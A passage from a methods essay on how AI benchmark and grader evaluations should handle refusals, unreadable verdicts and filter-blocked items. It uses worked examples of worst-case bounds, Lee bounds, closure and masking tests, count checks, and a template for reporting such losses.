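Sonnet's 1,000 requests produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 unreadable responses. *JudgeSense* counts an unreadable response as a disagreement, because the grader did finish an answer, but drops any pair of requests with a refusal. It dropped 130 of 500 pairs, so Sonnet's consistency could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746. The width of this range, 0.26, is again the dropped share, 130/500. The range would be wider if the bounds also treated unreadable responses as unknown results.

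One check in *JudgeSense* compares the Claude graders Sonnet, Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 on only the 187 of 250 items that all three answered under both wordings. This restriction changed the estimates by less than 0.01, so differences in which items the graders answered do not explain the differences between them. The check cannot show how Sonnet would have judged the items it refused. A change of wording can also cause a refusal, so leaving refusals out may hide part of the effect the test is meant to measure.

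Zhang and Martinez (2026) took a quicker approach in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They asked seven open-weight models to judge whether answers matched a reference, collected 52,500 judgments, and could read a verdict in 94.2% of them. They then calculated each model's total error rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted plus the share of right answers it rejected. This total changed by at most 0.061 depending on whether they counted the unreadable verdicts as acceptances, counted them as rejections or dropped them, so they dropped them.

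This is a useful check, but 0.061 is not a worst-case bound. Counting every unreadable verdict as an acceptance adds errors on wrong answers and removes possible errors on right ones, and counting them all as rejections does the reverse. Either way, the two effects partly cancel in the total. If 5.8% of verdicts were unreadable for right and wrong answers alike, both treatments would give the same total.

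The worst case would count each unreadable verdict as a mistake (accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one), and the best case would count each as correct. With 5.8% unreadable in both groups, the totals in these two cases would differ by 0.116, nearly twice the largest change that Zhang and Martinez found. An evaluator who recalculates a score under a few treatments should therefore include the ones that produce the highest and lowest values of that score. For plain accuracy, it is enough to count all the affected items as right, then all as wrong.

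### Trimming the group with fewer gaps

When two groups lose results at different rates, a third method is to discard some results from the more complete group before comparing them. The economist David Lee developed it to study Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. Researchers can observe wages only for people who have a job, and the programme may change who has one. Comparing the wages of employed people in the two groups could therefore mean comparing different kinds of people.

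*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) used Lee bounds to study how models treat information from different people. In the experiment, a participant draws a coloured chip and reports its colour, and the model rates the report's reliability from 0 to 1. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the researchers did not tell the models this. Some models often answered exactly 0.5, which gives the report no weight. Arnold and colleagues count this as declining to assess the person.

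With high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna declined to assess 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. Among those it assessed, it trusted the Black participants slightly more, at 0.85 on average compared with 0.81. That difference might be real, or it might arise because the model declined to assess the Black participants it would have trusted least.

To see how Lee bounds separate these possibilities, take 100 sessions with each description. The model assesses 54 of the Black participants and 91 of the white ones. The method then works as follows:

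1. Assume that describing a participant as Black never makes the model less likely to decline. The 54 sessions would then have produced an assessment with either description.
2. Only 54 of the 91 white sessions are comparable with them. The other 37 are sessions in which the model would have declined a Black participant, but nobody knows which ones they are.
3. Remove the 37 white sessions with the highest trust and compare the averages. This gives the largest possible advantage for Black participants.
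4. Put those sessions back, remove the 37 with the lowest trust instead, and compare again. This gives the smallest.

Arnold and colleagues found an advantage of 0.010 to 0.092 for Black participants at high effort, and 0.004 to 0.054 at low effort. Both ranges are above zero, so under this assumption, differences in how often the model declined cannot fully explain the extra trust. The result applies only to sessions in which the model would have assessed the participant under either description, and does not measure how much the model would have trusted the people it declined to assess.

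The bounds depend heavily on the assumption in the first step. If a Black description sometimes made the model assess a participant it would otherwise have declined, some of the 54 sessions would have no counterpart among the 91. Another model in the same study, GPT-5.6 Terra, declined white participants more often than Black ones at low effort, 47% against 35%, so the direction isn't the same for every model. An evaluator therefore has to justify the assumed direction for each model. Claude Opus 5 never declined, so it doesn't need the assumption, and it also trusted Black participants slightly more.

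Lee bounds are less helpful for scores that are simply right or wrong. Suppose an evaluator splits 200 items at random between two versions of a model. Version A answers 90 of its 100 items and gets 63 right (70%). Version B answers 60 and gets 45 right (75%). Lee bounds trim 30 of A's answers to match B's 60. A's score falls to 55% if all 30 were right and rises to 100% if they include all 27 wrong answers, so B could be from 20 points better to 25 points worse. The worst-case bounds for all 100 items in each half give almost the same range, from 22 points better to 28 worse. Trimming narrows the range much more when scores cluster around a typical value, as many trust ratings do.

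An evaluator comparing two models on the same benchmark rarely needs to trim, because the comparison can use just the items both models answered.

### The objection that wide bounds are useless

Many evaluators would rather publish a single number than a wide range. A range of 11% to 85% for Fable 5.1's reverse engineering score, for example, doesn't tell a customer whether to expect the model to solve most programs or very few. But Manski prefers a range of estimates to "precisely estimated nonsense", according to *Bounds Estimation*, a textbook chapter on his methods. *JudgeSense* similarly defends its wide bounds as better than a single estimate based on an assumption nobody can check.

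Bounds are wide only when many items drop out. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, fallback models helped Fable 5.1 on 23 of 267 attempts, so the bounds on its score are 79.0% and 87.6%. For many purposes, that range is precise enough without any correction.

Even wide bounds can show which model did better. Fable 5.1's lower bound on SRE Bench is 10.7%, and GPT-5.5 scored 3.8% with every version graded. Fable 5.1 therefore did better on these 262 versions, no matter what it would have done on the 195 for which it had help. GPT-6-Astra's bounds are 31 points apart, but its lower bound of 56.9% is above GPT-5.6 Sol's upper bound of 33.6%, so the refusals cannot affect that ranking.

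If the bounds of two models overlap, as they do for Fable 5.1 and the invented rival, the evaluator can use a range of r and the tipping point. Both are narrower claims than the worst-case bounds because they use additional evidence. Readers who reject that evidence can still rely on the bounds.

The upper bound of 85.1% matters most for deciding whether Fable 5.1 could be dangerous if its safeguards failed, since the 10.7% mainly measures how well the safeguards worked. The public test doesn't show that the model could solve 85.1% of the versions, but it can't rule that out. A safety case that depends on the model having weak reverse-engineering skills would need a test with the safeguards off.

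## Testing and reporting a correction

The worst-case bounds follow from the counts alone, but a single corrected score depends on efficiencies or weights that may be wrong. An evaluator should therefore test a correction before publishing it, starting with a routine test from particle physics.

### The closure test

Physicists can test an unfolding procedure on simulated events because they know the true values. In a closure test, they unfold the simulated measurements and check whether the result matches the simulated truth. Imagiro, Wynne's unfolding software, runs this test on every simulated sample the user supplies. It compares the corrected and true histograms bin by bin, and the test succeeds if χ² divided by the number of degrees of freedom is below 1. A value below 1 means, roughly, that the histograms differ by no more than random error would produce.

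An evaluator can do the same with invented results. Suppose she believes ε1 is 0.9 and ε2 is 0.6, and imagines a model that would get 70 of 100 items right. On average, the run would then contain 63 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Dividing 63 by ε1 and 18 by ε2 gives back the original 70 and 30. If she had swapped the two efficiencies in her code, she would have got 105 right answers out of 100 items and noticed the mistake.

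However, the test cannot show whether 0.9 and 0.6 are the right efficiencies. She used them both to remove the items and to put them back, so any other pair would have passed too. If the real efficiencies are 0.8 and 0.9, the run will contain about 56 right answers and 27 wrong ones. Her correction will then give the model 58% instead of 70%, while the answered-only score will be much closer, at 67%.

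Closure can look impressive for the same reason. In one of Wynne's demonstrations, the simulated detector adds a random error to each value, typically about half the value itself. Imagiro still recovers the true distribution perfectly because, as Wynne explains, it started with that distribution as its prior.

### Several priors, several simulations

A harder test is to unfold one simulated sample with the true distribution of another as the prior. Imagiro does this for every pair of samples, runs ten rounds for each, and records which round came closest to the truth. It then averages the best round over all pairs and uses the average to set the number of rounds for the real data.

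It then unfolds the real data once with each prior. The published value for each bin is the mean of the results, and the range of the central 68% counts as a systematic error. Wynne tried this on a bell curve centred on 5,000, using bell curves centred on 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 as priors. Leaving out the correct prior gave almost the same result. But the two wrong priors were centred equally far above and below the true centre, so their errors would tend to cancel in the mean.

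The spread covers only what the physicist varied. If all the priors share one table of detector probabilities and that table is wrong, the results can agree closely and all be wrong. Imagiro can build a separate table from each sample to check whether the table depends on the theory behind it. This check won't reveal a fault in the detector simulation if every sample went through the same simulation.

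With a perfect grader, the prior drops out of the formula, so every prior gives the same score, however bad the efficiencies are. The evaluator has to vary the efficiencies rather than the prior. In the run with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 dropped items, efficiency ratios of 0.8, 1 and 1.5 give would-be accuracies of 79%, 75% and 67%. This range depends entirely on the ratios she tried, so she should publish them too.

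Canelli and colleagues describe how physicists have gone further in recent measurements. The ATLAS team estimated the error from the prior separately from the error caused by possible faults in the detector simulation. To estimate the simulation error, they unfolded with events from a different simulation program, after adjusting the true values of those events to match those of the original simulation as closely as possible. Most of the remaining difference should then come from features that the unfolding ignores. Together, these two errors were the largest source of uncertainty in most of the measurement.

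T2K physicists altered their simulated data according to quantities that were not inputs to the unfolding, then checked whether the unfolding still recovered the true values. Physicists on CMS, an experiment at CERN, repeated the unfolding on many randomly varied datasets and counted how often the result agreed with the true values within its stated uncertainty.

### The masking test

Evaluators have something that physicists lack, which is real results with nothing missing. If another model answered every item, its full score is known, and the evaluator can use it to test a correction:

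1. Take the complete results of a model that dropped nothing.
2. Delete its scores on the items that the tested model dropped.
3. Apply the correction to what remains.
4. Compare the result with the model's full score.

In the earlier example, a filter blocked 30 of 40 life-science items and none of 60 general ones. Suppose a reference model answered all 100 items and got 51 general and 24 life-science items right, for a full score of 75%. It got 7 of the 10 unblocked life-science items right. After masking the blocked items, its answered-only score is 58/70, or 83%, and its score weighted by subject is 79%, so the weighting removes about half of the error.

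The other half remains because the reference model did better on the 10 surviving items (70%) than on the 30 blocked ones (57%). With only one reference model, this could easily be luck, since one of the ten answers changes the weighted score by 4 points. If several models show the same pattern, the surviving items are probably easier, and the evaluator should split life science into narrower bins.

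However, a masking test checks only whether the dropped items are unusual for other models, so it cannot detect a filter that responds to the tested model's own answers. In the earlier example of a filter that blocks good answers, the true score is 79% and the answered-only score is 75%. A reference model that gets 75% of both the scored and the dropped items right would still pass the masking test.

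The evaluator can at least measure how much such a filter would distort the results by deleting the reference model's right and wrong answers at different rates. For example, if the true score is 75%, removing 40% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones would lower the answered-only score to 69%. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* uses the same approach on simulated results. Like T2K's altered data, these deletions show how well the method handles a particular problem, but not whether the real data have that problem.

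### The count check

Next, because she knows N, the evaluator can check whether the corrected counts add up to it. As shown earlier, if the efficiencies are right, then apart from chance variation

k/ε1 + (m − k)/ε2 = N

Suppose someone proposes efficiencies of 0.9 and 0.8 for the run with 60 right and 20 wrong answers. The total is 66.7 + 25, or 91.7, which is 8.3 short of 100. If items drop out independently of each other, the standard deviation of this total is approximately

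√( k(1 − ε1)/ε1² + (m − k)(1 − ε2)/ε2² )

which comes to 3.7 here. The shortfall is about 2.2 standard deviations, and chance would produce a gap this large in only about one run in 40. Something is probably wrong with the proposed efficiencies. The standard deviation would be larger if items dropped out in batches, as they do when a server fails.

The check is more powerful on a large benchmark. Suppose a run of 1,000 items has 600 right answers, 200 wrong ones and 200 dropped items. The same two efficiencies then give a total of about 917. The shortfall is ten times as large as before, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of items, to about 11.7. The shortfall is therefore about seven standard deviations, so the proposed efficiencies are clearly wrong.

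A failed check does not show which efficiency to change. In the 100-item run, lowering ε1 from 0.9 to 0.8 brings the total to exactly 100 and gives a score of 75%. Lowering ε2 from 0.8 to 0.6 also brings the total to 100, but gives a score of 67%. Both pairs lie on the curve of solutions found earlier, which covers every score from 60% to 80%. Every pair on the curve gives a total of exactly 100, and nearby pairs also pass because the check allows for chance.

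A badly wrong pair of efficiencies can therefore pass both tests. In the closure example, the evaluator assumed efficiencies of 0.9 and 0.6 when the real ones were 0.8 and 0.9. Her corrected counts add up to 107, with a standard deviation of 6, so the count check does not detect that her score is 12 points too low.

Weighting by type of item always passes this check, because dividing the numbers of right and wrong answers in a bin by m_s/N_s makes them add up to N_s. Any correction that estimates how many of the dropped items the model would have got right and adds them to the count also always passes. The check is useful only for efficiencies that come from outside the run, such as those measured on another model or an earlier version of the filter.

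### What to publish

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the grader, read the transcripts of failed runs, and sort the failures into categories. It also advises them to record any reruns and whether the safeguards were on. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance with a section on analysing and reporting results, and it took comments until the end of March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

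Kashif and colleagues, who study refusals, recommend publishing the refusal rate before any filtering, because readers otherwise don't know the denominator of the final score. They also want separate rates for each group the test compares, and a third category for responses that begin with a disclaimer and then answer. The filter's mistakes also matter. In one of their datasets, it removed 67 responses, but a manual check confirmed only 63 of them as refusals.

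An overall loss rate can hide large differences between models. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) tested eight models and could not score 158 of 3,000 results, or 5.3%. Five models lost nothing, but one, Hermes, lost 30.4% of its results. Hermes hit the token limit in 32.4% of its responses, and no other model did so in more than 0.8%. Dropping the three affected models would leave a complete set of results, but it would mean discarding 1,125 results to remove 158 gaps.

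Sometimes the evaluator doesn't know the cause. Of the 4,012 responses in the original run of their LALA benchmark, Foster and colleagues report that 41 were blank. They list these by model and say their records don't fully explain them. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry in a table of causes, and it is more useful than a guess.

It also helps to publish the result under several treatments of the missing data. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested whether models know their own weaknesses and act on that knowledge. In one experiment, an outside system stopped models from working alone on subjects where they were weak, and Wang measured how far this reduced confident mistakes. Failed requests had left 28% of the task components in the analysis without a result. Wang found that the losses were not completely random and gave four estimates:

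| Treatment of missing results | Reduction in confident mistakes |
|---|---|
| Left out | 72.9% |
| Counted as incorrect | 55.5% |
| Weighted by the inverse of the response probability | 72.9% |
| Allowed to depend moderately on the unseen outcome | 12.3% to 77.8% |

The weights can correct only for differences that the log records, and the last row shows how much the result could depend on differences it doesn't record. The first and third rows alone could make the losses seem harmless. The second treatment, which Wang calls conservative, is far from the worst case because it adds mistakes both with and without the outside system. The size of the loss is also unclear. The dataset description puts failed requests at about 3–4% of trial records, which may be a different count from the 28%. Stating N and the number of drops beside each result would avoid this confusion.

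*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, excludes refusals and unreadable answers and reports how many there were for each model and condition. As a check, it repeats the analysis with each gap filled by the most common answer to that item. Combined with other choices, such as whether to keep a duplicate item, this gives 48 versions of the analysis. Filling in the most common answer is a fairly mild check, so a result that passes it could still change under the worst-case bounds.

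With so many versions, an evaluator who has already seen the scores can choose a flattering one, perhaps without meaning to. Many of the physicists in Canelli and colleagues' review avoided this by working "blinded". They developed the analysis on simulated data and looked at the real data only after the analysis had passed checks set in advance. The International Network similarly considers it best practice to agree on the experiments, and even review a draft report, before starting work with the model.

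An evaluator can't foresee every loss, and she may have to decide after the run how to handle a crash. She can still decide before looking at the scores, and she should report when she made the decision.

The table below is a completed report for the 100-item run. Its corrected score uses the reference model from the earlier example, which answered all 100 items and did worse on the 20 dropped ones.

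| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Items in the benchmark (N) | 100 |
| Scored items | 80 (60 right, 20 wrong) |
| Dropped items by cause | 12 refusals, 4 timeouts, 4 lost in a server crash |
| Fallback answers and other fake scores | None found |
| Answered-only score | 75% |
| Zero-filled score | 60% |
| Delivered accuracy | 62.5% (60/96), with refusals and timeouts wrong and crash losses left out |
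| Worst-case bounds on would-be accuracy | 60% to 80% |
| Corrected estimate of would-be accuracy | 69% (r = 1.33) |
| Assumption behind the correction | The dropped items are harder for the tested model to the same degree as for the reference model |
| Count check | Uninformative, because the correction already uses N |
| Rule for refusals and timeouts | Chosen before the run |
| Rule for crash losses | Chosen after the run, before seeing the scores |
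| Choice of correction | Made after seeing the scores |
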